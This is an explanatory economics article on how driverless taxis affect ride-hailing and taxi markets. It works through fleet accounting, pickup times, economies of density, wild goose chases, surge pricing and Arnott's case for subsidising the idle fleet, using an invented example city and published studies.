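# Economic effects of driverless vehicles on ride-hailing and taxi markets: pricing, fleet size and regulation

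## How taxi and ride-hailing markets work, and what changes without a driver

A driverless taxi is a car that carries paying passengers with nobody at the wheel. Such cars entered a market already served by licensed taxis and ride-hailing apps. In an ordinary taxi service, the driver accounts for over half of the total cost, according to *Autonomous vehicles* (2026), part of the International Energy Agency's outlook on electric cars. Economists want to know what happens to fares, waits, traffic and the number of cars once that cost disappears, and which of the rules that cities wrote for taxi drivers still make sense. The answers depend largely on the fact that even an empty taxi is useful to riders, because having one nearby shortens their wait.

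### From the street corner to the app

The oldest way to find a taxi is to hail one on the street or go to a stand. The rider takes whichever car comes first, with little chance to compare its price or condition with the next one. Reck and Axhausen (2018), in *Should markets of autonomous taxis be regulated?*, list this lack of information among the traditional reasons for regulating taxis. Cities typically issued a limited number of taxi licences and fixed the fare, often as a starting charge plus a rate for distance and time. The limit on licences also protected existing holders from new competitors.

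To get a dispatched taxi, a rider telephones a company, which sends an available car. Ride-hailing does the same with software. A platform is a company that matches riders with cars through an app and sets the fare, whether or not it owns the cars. Uber, Lyft and the Chinese company Didi mostly rely on drivers who use their own cars, choose when to work, and receive the fare minus the platform's commission. *Ride-hailing and Urban Transportation* (Hall, 2026) concludes from earlier research that riders adopted ride-hailing because it is cheaper and more reliable than a taxi and arrives faster. Uber, Lyft and Didi arranged more than 28 billion trips in 2024, including deliveries. In the United States, ride-hailing made up only 0.4% of personal trips in 2022, but that was nearly eight times the share of taxis and limousines.

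Driverless taxis work like dispatched ones. Reck and Axhausen expected street hailing to disappear because there would be no driver to notice a raised hand.

### Where a car's hour goes

A dispatched car in service is always in one of three states. It is idle, with no rider aboard and no ride assigned; or it is driving to a pickup; or it is carrying a rider. The time an assigned car takes to reach the rider is the pickup time, *w*. If *t* is the length of the ride, each trip ties up a car for *w* + *t*, and the three states add up to the fleet:

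fleet = idle cars + trips per hour × (pickup time + ride time)

This accounting identity holds in any city where demand is steady over the hour. In an imaginary city, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, riders make 1,200 trips an hour. A pickup takes 5 minutes and a ride takes 15, so each trip occupies a car for a third of an hour, and 400 cars are busy at any moment. Of those, 300 are carrying riders and 100 are on their way to pick one up. Another 100 cars are idle, so the fleet is 500.

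The identity counts only cars in service, so a company whose cars must also charge and visit a depot has to own more than 500. The pickup time, *w*, also varies. When few cars are idle, the nearest one is farther away, so *w* rises and every trip occupies a car for longer.

### Costs, surplus and welfare

Suppose that a car in service costs $30 an hour, driver included. This is the cost per car-hour, *c*. The 500 cars then cost $15,000 an hour, an average of $12.50 for each of the 1,200 trips. Marginal cost is the cost of one more trip. If the number of idle cars stays at 100, and the pickup time therefore stays at 5 minutes, one more trip takes a third of a car-hour, which costs $10. The $2.50 difference is the cost of the idle cars per trip, which a fare equal to marginal cost would not cover.

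Riders spend time as well as money on a trip. If a rider values an hour of waiting at $24, the 5-minute pickup adds $2, and a ride with a fare of $12.50 has a full price of $14.50. A rider willing to accept a full price of up to $20 gains $5.50. Consumer surplus is the sum of these gains over all riders. Hall cites an estimate of $1.60 of surplus for every dollar spent on Uber's basic service, based on how riders reacted to the company's changing prices.

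Demand elasticity measures how strongly riders respond to price. With an elasticity of −1.5, a 10% fare cut brings about 15% more trips, raising the imaginary city's total from 1,200 an hour to 1,380. The more elastic the demand, the more of the effect of a cheaper car-hour is extra traffic rather than savings on existing trips.

An external cost falls on people who are neither buying nor selling the ride, such as a motorist stuck behind a taxi or a neighbour breathing its exhaust. Reck and Axhausen use the usual definition of welfare, which is consumer surplus plus sellers' surplus. External costs have to be subtracted from that total. Sellers' surplus includes whatever drivers earn above the least they would have accepted, so a driverless service can lower fares and raise profits while some former drivers lose out, and the total doesn't show how these gains and losses are distributed.

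### What takes the driver's place

Without a driver, the car becomes the main expense, and it costs the same whether or not anyone is riding in it. The IEA puts the price of a current vehicle from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, at around $70,000, down from more than $100,000 for its first commercial model. The Chinese company Baidu announced in 2025 that it could build its RT6 for under $30,000. Over an assumed life of five years, ignoring interest, a $70,000 car costs about $38 a day, which works out to about $2 a ride at 19 rides a day and nearly $8 at five.

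On ride-hailing platforms, human drivers bear much of this risk. When a driver waits an hour without a request, the platform pays little or nothing for that time. A company that owns driverless cars bears the cost of every idle hour itself.

Each Waymo car gives about 19 rides a day, based on the fleet of 3,000 cars and over 400,000 rides a week that Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) gives for February 2026. Uber drivers in California made about 15 trips a day in 2019–20 while working only four to five hours, according to state data in Truslow and Higgins (2026), in *Shared Roadways*. So a Waymo car, available in principle around the clock, was doing little more in a day than a part-time driver. The comparison is rough, because Waymo's fleet count presumably includes cars that were charging, under repair or not yet in service. Results also differ a good deal between cities. Truslow and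 Higgins's figures for Austin in mid-2025 work out at about 36 rides per car per day.

Driverless taxis still need people to help when a car cannot work out what to do, to fetch it when it stops, and to clean, charge and repair it. *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* (Salvador, 2026) summarises research at George Washington University which found that automation splits some of the driver's tasks among several jobs, merges others into new ones and adds roles that no taxi firm had before. The saving comes from having one employee look after many cars. Waymo reports about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time, or one for every 43 cars. At an assumed $40 an hour per assistant, remote assistance costs about $1 per car-hour. The staffing figure is the company's own, and it leaves out workers in the depots and on the street.

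Some costs fall without a driver, including insurance. Pony AI's *截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), the quarterly results of a Chinese operator, puts the insurance premium on one of its newest cars at about 40% of the premium on a human-driven taxi, compared with about 50% in 2025. This is a company's claim to investors, though an insurer had to agree to the price.

Human drivers decide for themselves when to work. When fares rise on a rainy Friday night, more of them log on, and when business is slow they go home or use the car for something else. A driverless fleet has a fixed size, at least over weeks or months. A higher fare at rush hour still rations the cars among riders, but it cannot bring out cars that the company does not own. Truslow and Higgins, of the Eno Center for Transportation, a research organisation, conclude that driverless cars will serve the steady part of demand and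 human drivers the peaks. Lyft, which depends on human drivers, paid for the study, though Eno kept editorial control. The mechanism the study describes is sound regardless of who funded it, but its further claim that such mixed networks may be permanent favours Lyft's business.

Once a company owns a driverless car, running it for another hour costs only electricity, wear and some support, so it pays to keep cars on the road when few drivers want to work, such as at four in the morning. In San Francisco, Truslow and Higgins found that Waymo rides cost less than human-driven ones in the early morning but more for most of the day.

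### How much cheaper is it?

In *Modeling the operational and labor costs of autonomous robotaxi services*, the academics Kaplan, Nurullaeva and Helveston (2024) compared the costs of a conventional taxi service and a driverless one. They built their cost models from direct observation of working services, company and regulatory documents, and interviews with 27 experts. The driverless service was cheaper to operate, although labour remained a significant expense. They estimated that if driverless cars took over the taxi trade, the number of frontline jobs would fall by between 57% and 76%, and the remaining jobs would tend to pay better. Competitiveness depended most on how intensively the cars were used. Costs rose steeply when each worker could look after only a few cars, but companies did not need to be very large to avoid this.

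Figures per mile are harder to find and less reliable. Live in the Future's *A Car With No Steering Wheel Will Start Charging Passengers Monday* gives operating costs of $0.64 a mile for Waymo, $0.69 for Amazon's Zoox and $0.28 for Tesla. The site's standing is unclear, and its figures are best treated as rough. By its estimate, a safety monitor in the passenger seat adds $0.46 a mile to Tesla's cost, which would make Tesla the most expensive of the three.

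In China, companies have begun to report that individual cars break even. Baidu told investors in August 2025 that its service, Apollo Go, had done so in Wuhan. This means only that a car's revenue covered its direct operating costs, according to 虎嗅网's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026), an analysis on the Chinese business site Huxiu. Pony AI makes a similar claim for Guangzhou and Shenzhen, but its calculation excludes research at headquarters, launches in new cities and expansion abroad, according to 虎嗅网's *小马智行* (2026). With those costs included, the company had an adjusted operating loss of 391 million yuan on revenue of 299 million in the third quarter of 2026. 东方财富网's *Robotaxi双子星三季报* (2026) reports that its rival WeRide was also losing money.

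These results are compatible. A driverless car can be cheap to run per hour while its operator loses a lot of money, because engineering and mapping cost about the same for a thousand cars as for ten thousand. Fares are not yet evidence of lower costs, since the IEA still finds driverless rides more expensive than ordinary ride-hailing in both countries, although the gap is shrinking.

A plausible assumption for the imaginary city is that removing the driver cuts *c* from $30 to a little under $15, and that sensors, support staff and depots raise it again to $18. With the same 500 cars and 1,200 trips, the average cost of a trip falls from $12.50 to $7.50 and the marginal cost from $10 to $6. In practice, both the fleet and the number of trips would change at those prices.

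### The industry in late 2026

Waymo is by far the largest operator in the United States. It opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026, bringing it to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). It had roughly 4,000 cars in October and was aiming for 8,000 by the end of the year and 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to Semafor (cited in Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). Waymo does not say how many cars it runs in each city, but Bloomberg estimates more than 1,200 in San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix, or about two thirds of the fleet (reproduced in Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*). Rides in California alone reached about 357,000 a week in September, according to the state regulator's data (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record,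 But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*), only slightly fewer than Waymo's nationwide total seven months earlier.

Waymo's American rivals are much smaller. Tesla's cars drove more miles than Waymo's in Austin for one week in October, but Waymo drove about seven times as many nationwide, according to *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026). Zoox received a federal exemption in July that lets it deploy up to 2,500 cars a year for two years, which Salvador rightly describes as permission rather than a forecast.

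Chinese totals need more care because companies count cities and cars differently. Apollo Go's count of 30 cities worldwide includes places where it is only testing. Its cars covered about 34 million kilometres in the third quarter (杨, 2026, *百度Q3财报*), less than half the distance Waymo would cover in three months at its February pace. Apollo Go's service in Wuhan, where it had first broken even, stopped after a number of cars stalled in the streets at the end of March. Parts of the city have since reopened, and in November the company was running road tests there before a staged return to commercial rides. Pony AI had 2,768 cars on September 30 and a target of 3,500 for the end of the year. WeRide had more than 1,800 at the end of July, some of them outside China.

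Waymo, Pony AI and WeRide together had over 8,500 cars by the autumn, more than the 8,000 that the IEA counted worldwide at the end of 2025. These cars are still a tiny part of ride-hailing. At its February pace, Waymo would provide about 21 million rides a year, less than 0.1% of the trips and deliveries that Uber, Lyft and Didi arranged in 2024. The IEA's chapter and *Here at last*, a report from the consultancy BCG, both give forecasts of 700,000 to 3 million driverless taxis worldwide in 2035. BCG expects them to stay concentrated in large, high-wage cities for at least a decade. Removing the driver saves the most money in those cities because drivers cost the most there.

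## Economies of density: why more cars and riders shorten the wait

Large cities appeal to a taxi company because it can save high wages there, and also because riders and cars are close together, so the nearest idle car is seldom far away. If trips and cars both double in the same area, each rider waits less, even though the number of cars per trip is unchanged. Economists call this an economy of density, meaning that the cost of a trip, including the rider's waiting time, falls as trips and cars in an area increase.

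An economy of scale comes from spreading a fixed cost, such as software or a depot, over more trips, wherever those trips take place. *A bottleneck model with shared autonomous vehicles* (Satsukawa and Takayama, 2025) models driverless commuting using this idea alone. The average cost of a trip is *m* + *F*/*N*, where *m* is the cost of carrying one more commuter, *F* is the fixed cost and *N* is the number of commuters using the service. The wait for a car is constant, however many cars there are. A company that opened in a second, identical city could halve *F*/*N* by using the same software in both, but the wait in each city would not change.

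Ride-hailing apps also have a separate network effect, in which riders and drivers attract each other. Hall points out that platforms gain less from this than textbook models predict, because drivers typically work for several apps and riders can switch easily. A company that owns driverless cars has no drivers to attract and decides for itself how many cars to run, but riders still wait less when more cars are idle nearby.

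### The pickup-time law

Suppose that idle cars stand at random points across a city, with an average of ρ per square kilometre, and that the platform always sends the nearest one. The nearest car is more than *x* kilometres away only if a circle of radius *x* around the rider contains no idle car. On average such a circle contains πρ*x*² idle cars, and the probability that it contains none is e^(−πρ*x*²). Adding up this probability over all distances gives the average distance to the nearest car:

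average distance = 1 / (2√ρ)

Four times as many idle cars therefore halve the distance. To get the pickup time, multiply by a factor for the detours that streets impose and divide by the speed of traffic. In a city of fixed size, all the constants fit into one number, *K*:

*w* = *K* / √(idle cars)

The imaginary city in the previous section had no area, so its pickup time could not depend on the number of idle cars. From here on, it covers 100 square kilometres and has 2,000 trips an hour, each lasting 15 minutes. Cars travel at 20 kilometres an hour, and the road distance to a pickup is 1.3 times the straight-line distance. These numbers are also invented and replace the earlier trips and fleet, but a car-hour still costs $30 with a driver and $18 without. The average road distance to the nearest idle car is then 6.5/√(idle cars) kilometres, and dividing by the speed gives a *K* of 0.325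 hours.

With 650 cars, the fleet identity holds when 75 are idle. A pickup takes 2.25 minutes, so another 75 cars are driving to riders and the remaining 500 are carrying them.

| | Trips an hour | Cars | Idle cars | Pickup time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2,000 | 650 | 75 | 2.25 min |
| Twice the trips and cars, same area | 4,000 | 1,300 | 210 | 1.35 min |
| Twice the trips and cars, twice the area | 4,000 | 1,300 | 150 | 2.25 min |
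| Twice the trips, same area and pickup time | 4,000 | 1,225 | 75 | 2.25 min |

Doubling the number of cars and riders in the same area saves each rider 0.9 minutes, which is worth 36 cents if a rider's time is valued at $24 an hour. If the area doubles too, the gain disappears. The company could instead keep the old pickup time and do without 75 of the extra cars, which would save 56 cents a trip with drivers but only 34 cents without them. Automation makes spare cars cheaper but doesn't change the value of riders' time, so a driverless company has more reason to pass on the gain as shorter waits.

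The wait depends on how many cars are free as well as on fleet size. In *Competition in the Robotaxi world*, Templeton gives the example of a company with 500 cars and 300 customers, which has 200 cars free, while a rival with 1,000 cars and 850 customers has only 150.

The assumption that cars are randomly positioned is too optimistic. In *The Increasing Gap Dynamics in a General Spatial Matching Model*, Fielbaum, Cominetti and Correa (2026) studied what happens when a platform keeps sending the nearest car. Each dispatch leaves a gap between the remaining idle cars. The next rider is more likely to appear in a large gap, and sending a car from the edge of that gap widens it further. For cars on a circle, they proved that a random arrangement tends to get worse. They also simulated Manhattan with 1,500 cars and 14,213 real morning requests spread over five hours, with the idle cars evenly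 spaced at the start. Average waits rose even while the number of idle cars was rising.

Better matching hardly helped in small examples on the circle. Sending the nearest car was at most 10% worse for riders than the best possible rule, and the gaps appeared under both. Moving idle cars into the gaps beforehand is more promising, although Fielbaum and colleagues warn that it may achieve little at busy times. A company that owns its cars can reposition them itself, whereas a platform has to persuade its drivers to move. The square-root law underestimates pickup times for a fleet that does not reposition its cars.

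### The wild goose chase

The same 650 cars can also serve the same 2,000 trips much less efficiently, with only 29 cars idle. The nearest idle car is then farther away, and a pickup takes 3.6 minutes. These longer pickups keep 121 cars driving to riders at any moment instead of 75, which is why so few are idle. Riders wait about 60% longer, with no benefit to the company.

Castillo, Knoepfle and Weyl (2017), in *Surge Pricing Solves the Wild Goose Chase*, named this state after the English expression for a long and futile pursuit. The economist Arnott had described it in 1996 but regarded it as a curiosity. Their model starts from the fleet identity, rearranged to give the number of trips that a fleet can provide:

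trips per hour = (fleet − idle cars) / (pickup time + ride time)

When pickup times are short, a fleet can serve more trips if pickups take slightly longer, because fewer cars have to stand idle. Past a certain point, the longer pickups take up more car time than is freed by keeping fewer cars idle, and the number of trips falls. In the imaginary city, trips peak at about 2,030 an hour, with 48 idle cars and pickups of 2.8 minutes, so the 650 cars are working close to their limit.

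A platform can tell which side of the peak it is on by dividing its idle cars by the cars on their way to a pickup. Castillo and colleagues call this ratio slack. Under the square-root law, a slack below one half means the market is in a wild goose chase. The imaginary city has a slack of 1 in its good state and 0.24 in its bad one.

Long pickups tie up cars in any fleet, with or without drivers. With human drivers, the resulting drop in trips also lowers earnings, so some drivers log off and even fewer cars are available. A driverless fleet avoids this second loss.

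Castillo and colleagues looked for this pattern in Uber's records for Manhattan from December 2016 to February 2017. When they compared periods with similar numbers of drivers working, completed trips fell once pickup times became very long, most clearly when few drivers were working. Slack was below one half in 11.4% of half-hour periods and below one quarter in 1.4%. They put Manhattan's threshold for wild goose chases between those two values, so the problem did occur but was uncommon. As slack approached one half, more riders cancelled and more people opened the app to find no car nearby. Uber was already using surge pricing, which raises fares when cars are scarce, and this presumably made wild goose chases less frequent. One of the three economists worked for Uber, which supplied the data.

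### Two ways to prevent it

Raising the fare works by reducing requests. If riders in the imaginary city request 2,000 trips an hour however long the wait, 29 idle cars is a tipping point. With fewer than that, requests take idle cars faster than finished rides release them, and the shortage makes itself worse. At the elasticity of −1.5 in the previous section, a fare increase of a little over 3% would cut requests by 5%, to 1,900 an hour. The tipping point would drop to 15 idle cars, so a city that had 29 would recover until 118 cars were idle and a pickup took 1.8 minutes.

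Setting the fare too low is much more harmful than setting it too high. When Castillo and colleagues fitted their model to Manhattan, a fare 30% below the best level reduced welfare by 41%, while one 30% above it reduced welfare by less than 4%. A platform that had to charge the same fare all week would therefore choose a high one, at the 92nd percentile of the fares it would otherwise set hour by hour. In their model, surge pricing mainly allows cheaper rides in quiet hours. The difference between the two losses is probably smaller for a driverless fleet, since part of the 41% comes from drivers who stop working when fares are low. But a regulator who holds down rush-hour fares could still leave cars spending too much of their time driving to distant pickups.

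The alternative is to refuse requests from riders who are too far from an idle car. *To Own or Not to Own?* (2026), a model of private driverless cars that their owners share, derives the average pickup time under such a limit. As idle cars become very scarce, the average approaches two thirds of the maximum allowed rather than growing without bound. With a limit of five minutes, the same formulas imply that the imaginary city would turn away about 21 of its 2,000 requests an hour. Refusing them would raise the number of idle cars from 75 to 88, cut the average pickup time to about 2 minutes and eliminate the bad state. At 2,200 requests an hour, more than the fleet could serve without a limit, the platform would have to refuse about 7%.

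That looks worthwhile at 1% and less so at 7%. A distance limit turns away riders because of where they are, even if they would have paid more, while a higher fare discourages those who value the trip least. Castillo and colleagues add that platforms sell reliability and dislike refusing anyone. Uber's limit was around twenty minutes, which ruled out only extreme cases. The version of their paper published in *Management Science* in 2025, *Matching and Pricing in Ride Hailing*, concludes that some changes to matching prevent wild goose chases but that surge pricing performs better. Better matching rules may still be possible, however. *Repositioning, Ride-matching, and Abandonment in On-demand Ride-hailing Platforms* (2025) proposes a rule with two distance limits instead of one, designed to remove the inefficient outcomes.

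### Evidence from real cities

If density matters, a small platform should struggle most where its cars are far apart. Ghili and Kumar (2021), in *Spatial Distribution of Supply and the Role of Market Thickness*, tested this in New York. Market thickness means the number of riders and cars available to each other. Nobody records the rides people wanted but could not get, so Ghili and Kumar relied on the observation that most people who ride into a neighbourhood soon have to leave it. If a platform brings in many more riders than it takes out, its cars are probably harder to get there.

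In July 2017 Lyft carried only about 60 riders out of Staten Island, New York's least dense borough, for every 100 it brought in. Uber, which was four times as large in the city, had no such gap, so the borough's buses or its residents' habits are unlikely to have been the cause. A year later Lyft had grown and its gap had largely closed, while Via, a much smaller platform, had a wide gap. Across the city's taxi zones, a doubling in the density of arrivals was associated with about 5% more departures per arrival. Ghili and Kumar estimate that a platform needed 3.3 to 3.6 million rides a month to serve New York's outer areas properly.

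Part of the reason is that drivers avoid long pickups, for which they usually earn nothing. In records of 820,000 trips on Ride Austin, a non-profit app in Texas, drivers were more likely to log off after a drop-off in places where the next pickup would probably be long. A company with driverless cars decides where they wait, which should help the suburbs, but it would probably still not serve them as well as denser areas. The journal version of the New York research, *Spatial Distribution of Access to Service*, finds that platforms gain by reducing the imbalance but not by eliminating it, because long pickups are costly to them too.

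Other economists treat rides as an output with two inputs, riders and available cars. Returns are increasing if doubling both inputs more than doubles the rides. In *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies*, Li, Liu and Sundararajan (2026) divided Lyft's data for greater Los Angeles into 525 combinations of area, day and time. They found increasing returns on average, though they describe the result as preliminary. When a new pay guarantee led Lyft's drivers to work longer hours in 2024, waits in the ten busiest areas fell by about 3%.

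In Shenzhen, China, street taxis showed economies of density but an app-based service did not. Zhang, Chen and colleagues, in *An efficiency paradox of uberization*, compared the two in 277 local markets during one week in 2016. They estimated that doubling the numbers of both waiting riders and vacant cars roughly tripled pickups by street taxis but did not quite double those by the app. They argue that an app makes all the waiting riders compete for the same cars, which cancels the benefit of having more cars nearby.

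Which result applies depends on how often riders have to compete for cars. If every request immediately gets the nearest idle car, the square-root law implies that doubling waiting riders and idle cars multiplies trips by 2.8. The model that Zhang and colleagues use describes a platform that is short of cars better than one with spare cars. Their estimate also assumes the same productivity across the city, although in their theory productivity depends on traffic speed, so slow downtown streets may have lowered the estimate. Castillo and Mathur (2023), in *Matching and Network Effects in Ride-Hailing*, avoided such estimates by simulating the matching process directly. They found increasing returns large enough to justify a subsidy of around $2 a trip. They also found that the standard formula, which both the Los Angeles and Shenzhen studies use, does not describe the process well. On balance,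 the evidence supports increasing returns for dispatched cars, but the effect is not equally strong everywhere.

### Dense centres, street hailing and shared rides

The gain shrinks as cars become plentiful. In the imaginary city, going from 75 idle cars to 150 saves each rider 40 seconds, while going from 300 to 375 saves 7. Templeton suggests that two minutes is quick enough for most people, which would make further savings worth even less. Street layout also limits the gain, since a car one block away in Manhattan may still have to drive around the block. Castillo and colleagues found that where cars were dense, doubling the number of idle cars would cut the pickup time by only about 16%, compared with 29% under the square-root law. Ghili and Kumar likewise found that extra density made less difference in New York's busiest zones. A growing driverless fleet should therefore shorten waits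 most in suburbs and smaller cities. A newcomer with few cars is at the greatest disadvantage, which affects how many companies a city can support.

With street hailing, by contrast, the rider waits for a vacant taxi to pass, so doubling the number of vacant taxis halves the wait. Wild goose chases cannot occur, because no car is sent to a distant pickup. But the driver has to notice the rider, which in Shenzhen happened only within about 36 metres, according to Zhang and colleagues. In downtown Shenzhen, street taxis made more pickups than the app, with fewer vacant cars and shorter estimated waits, while the app did better in the suburbs. *Density of demand and the benefit of Uber* reports a similar contrast in New York, where Uber's arrival was worth only about 10 cents a ride to consumers in the densest areas but more than a dollar in the least dense. Driverless taxis that take bookings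 only through an app therefore give up street hailing in dense areas, where it works best.

Pooling, in which strangers share a car, adds to the supply of nearby cars because a car that already has a rider can collect another. Suppose that 300 cars in the imaginary city carry a single rider and that one in five of them is heading the right way for a new request. Those 60 cars and the 75 idle ones make 135 to choose from, and the pickup time falls from 2.25 minutes to 1.7. The detour lengthens the trip for the passenger already aboard. Castillo and colleagues hold the share of suitable cars fixed, but it presumably rises with demand, since with more riders it is likelier that two are going the same way. Pooling would then have its own economy of density, with more riders shortening both detours and waits. Pooling does not prevent wild goose chases, and Castillo and colleagues think it might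 make them worse. That is plausible, because a long pickup now delays a passenger who is already in the car.

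## The first-best fare and the subsidy it needs

A rider who books a taxi helps support a larger fleet, which shortens other people's waits, but has no reason to consider that benefit. Arnott (1996), in *Taxi Travel Should Be Subsidized*, argued that the best fare is too low to cover a taxi company's costs and that the government should make up the difference. In an earlier version, *Two Notes*, Arnott and Anas (1993) had already set the subsidy equal to the cost of the taxis' idle time when the numbers of trips and taxis are at their best levels.

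The first-best is the combination of fares and fleet size that maximises total welfare when subsidies and road tolls are both available. It assumes that the government can raise money for the subsidy without harming the rest of the economy, and that either the roads are uncongested or every driver pays a toll equal to the cost of the delay they cause.

### Arnott's premises

Arnott (2019), in *Incentive Regulation of Transportation Network Companies*, restated the same model and adapted it to ride-hailing. In the model, requests are equally frequent and traffic moves at the same speed everywhere in the city. All trips are the same length, and conditions do not change over time. Riders request cars at random points and travel in random directions, so drop-offs are also at random points. The dispatcher sends the nearest idle car.

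Together these assumptions produce the square-root law for pickup times. Arnott doubles the straight-line distance to account for detours, a larger allowance than in the example city. In his example, a downtown has 44 cars per square mile, a quarter of them idle, and traffic moves at six miles an hour. The average pickup takes three minutes.

In the model, riders decide how often to travel based on the full price, and they care only about the average wait. Someone with a train to catch also cares about the chance of an unusually long wait, which probably makes idle cars more valuable than the model implies.

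The 1996 version has a fixed number of taxis, as in cities that limited licences, whereas in the 2019 version more drivers work when they can earn more. A driverless fleet is closer to the 1996 version because its size does not depend on drivers' pay.

### Deriving the fare

Let *v* be the value of an hour of a rider's waiting time. Serving the city for an hour then costs

total cost = *c* × (idle cars + trips × (ride time + *w*)) + *v* × trips × *w*

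The first part is the cost of the fleet, and the second is the cost of riders' waiting time. Time in the car is left out because it does not depend on the number of cars.

Now add 1% more idle cars. The fleet's cost goes up by 1% of *c* × idle cars. By the square-root law, pickups become about half a percent shorter, and every hour of pickup time saved frees an hour of a car's time and an hour of a rider's, worth *c* + *v* together. Extra idle cars are worth having until the cost and the saving are equal:

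*c* × idle cars = ½ × trips × (*c* + *v*) × *w*

Since *w* = *K*/√(idle cars), the best number of idle cars is

idle cars = (trips × *K* × (*c* + *v*) / 2*c*)^(2/3)

Dividing the first of these equations by *c* × trips × *w* shows that the ratio of idle cars to cars on their way to a pickup is ½ × (1 + *v*/*c*). This is always above one half, so a first-best fleet is never in a wild goose chase. Vignon, Yin and Ke (2023), in *Regulating the ride-hailing market in the age of uberization*, report that a monopoly and a pair of competing companies also avoid this.

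To find the fare, suppose that riders make one more trip an hour. The trip occupies a car for the ride and the pickup, at a cost of *c* × (ride time + *w*). The new rider's own waiting costs *v* × *w*, but the rider already bears that. There is no need to add anything for a change in the number of idle cars, because near the cheapest number a small change makes almost no difference to total cost. The first-best fare is therefore

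fare = *c* × (ride time + *w*)

At this fare, people travel only when the trip is worth at least the car time and waiting time it uses. The fare revenue covers the cost of every car that is carrying a rider or driving to one, but not the cost of idle cars, so the company loses exactly *c* times the number of idle cars.

A company that could not add cars for the extra trip should still charge the same amount. With 650 human-driven cars and 2,000 trips an hour, one more trip would lengthen the other riders' pickups by about half a second each. That adds up to 17.25 minutes, which costs $8.63 if a rider's time is worth $30 an hour. The trip's car time also costs $8.63. Arnott describes this delay as an external effect, since a rider who takes an idle car ignores the longer waits of the people who ask next. The fare charges riders for that delay. A driver who joins the fleet shortens waits, and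 the subsidy pays for that benefit.

The one half in the idle-car condition comes from the square-root law and is smaller where extra cars do less to shorten pickups. At the high densities that Castillo and colleagues studied, it would be about one quarter. It would then be worth paying for fewer idle cars, so the subsidy would be smaller. But the loss would still equal the cost of the idle cars, because that part of Arnott's result requires only that more idle cars mean shorter waits.

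### The example city with and without drivers

From here on, riders in the example city would pay $30 to avoid an hour of waiting, instead of $24. A driverless car-hour costs $12 instead of $18, assuming cars become cheaper and each support worker looks after more of them. The table still includes $18 as an intermediate case.

| Cost per car-hour | Trips an hour | Idle cars | Pickup time | Fare | Subsidy per trip | Subsidy per hour | Subsidy as share of operating cost |
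|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30, human driver | 2,000 | 75 | 2.3 min | $8.63 | $1.13 | $2,250 | 12% |
| $18, driverless | 2,000 | 91 | 2.0 min | $5.11 | $0.82 | $1,640 | 14% |
| $12, driverless | 2,000 | 109 | 1.9 min | $3.37 | $0.65 | $1,310 | 16% |
| $12, driverless | 4,000 | 173 | 1.5 min | $3.30 | $0.52 | $2,080 | 14% |

Removing the driver lowers *c*, the hourly cost of a car, from $30 to $12, or by 60%. The value of avoiding an hour of pickup time, for the car and rider together, falls by only 30%, from $60 to $42, because the rider's time is still worth $30 an hour. The optimal number of idle cars therefore rises by 45%, which shortens pickups by 17%.

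With driverless cars, the fare falls by slightly more than 60%, since each trip also occupies a car for a little less time. The public subsidy per trip falls by only 42%, because there are more idle cars to pay for, though each costs less. The subsidy's share of operating cost rises, because it equals the proportion of the fleet that is idle.

If trips double, the best number of idle cars and the hourly subsidy both rise by 59%. That subsidy is spread over twice as many trips, so the subsidy per trip falls by 21%. The fare hardly changes because most of it pays for the 15-minute ride, which takes as long as before.

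At 4,000 trips an hour, the driverless subsidy is still slightly below the $2,250 the city would have paid with human drivers, but it would exceed that amount at about 4,500 trips. The full price falls by more than half, from $9.75 to about $4, so trips would double even at an elasticity of about −0.8. Cheaper cars could therefore increase the total subsidy the government pays.

Small services need the largest subsidy per trip. At 500 trips an hour, a driverless service would need $1.04 a trip, or 22% of operating cost, but the total would be only $520 an hour. If a city wanted to try Arnott's policy, it would cost less to start with a new service or a quiet suburb than with a busy centre.

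Castillo and Mathur estimate the subsidy at around $2 a trip, more than any in the table. The amounts need not match, because the example city's numbers are invented, but they suggest that the right subsidy is at most a few dollars a trip.

### Shared cars and pooled rides

*Aggregate Modeling and Equilibrium Analysis of the Crowdsourcing Market for Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) finds that a platform's ride service can also run a deficit at the first-best when the platform rents driverless cars from private owners instead of owning them. The problem is worst at the start, when few people own driverless cars. A platform that can't afford to buy its own then has to send cars over long distances, which makes the service unattractive.

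Pooling changes the first-best fare more than it changes the reason for a subsidy. Vignon, Yin and Ke, in *Regulating ridesourcing services with product differentiation and congestion externality*, model a platform that offers both solo and pooled rides. In their model, the market still needs a subsidy when congestion is low, for the same reason that traditional taxis do. Jokinen (2016), in *Economic Perspectives on Automated Demand Responsive Transportation and Shared Taxi Services*, derives welfare-maximising policies for services that pick up and drop off passengers along a changing route. His model includes the distance that one more trip adds to the route and passengers' detours.

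Because a pooled rider shares the car, the first-best fare covers only the time added to the car's route and the delay to anyone already aboard. Suppose that picking up a second rider adds 6 minutes to the route and delays one passenger by 6 minutes, and that the passenger's time is worth $30 an hour. With a human driver, the car time costs $3 and the delay costs $3, so the pooled fare is $6, well below the solo fare of $8.63. Without a driver, the car time costs only $1.20 but the delay still costs $3, so the pooled fare is $4.20, above the solo fare of $3.37.

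Removing the driver weakens the case for pooling on uncongested roads, because it makes cars cheaper without making passengers' time less valuable. The result would change if the detour were shorter or if pooling took cars off a crowded road.

### What the taxes cost

Arnott's result assumes that a dollar of subsidy costs taxpayers a dollar. In practice it costs more, because taxes discourage people from working or buying things. The subsidy is still worthwhile only if its benefits exceed this higher cost.

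Suppose the elasticity of trips with respect to the full price is −1.5. Without a subsidy, riders would have to pay for the idle cars, and some would stop using the service. In the example city with human drivers, riders would lose about $2,450 an hour and taxpayers would save $2,250, so the subsidy produces a net gain of only $200 an hour, or 9 cents per dollar of subsidy. With driverless cars, the net gain is about $155 an hour on a subsidy of $1,310, or 12 cents per dollar.

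The first dollar of subsidy yields more than these averages, a net gain of about 19 cents with drivers and 26 cents without. Lowering the fare slightly from the level at which the company breaks even brings back riders who value the trip at well above its marginal cost. The last dollar yields no net gain because the fare has by then reached marginal cost.

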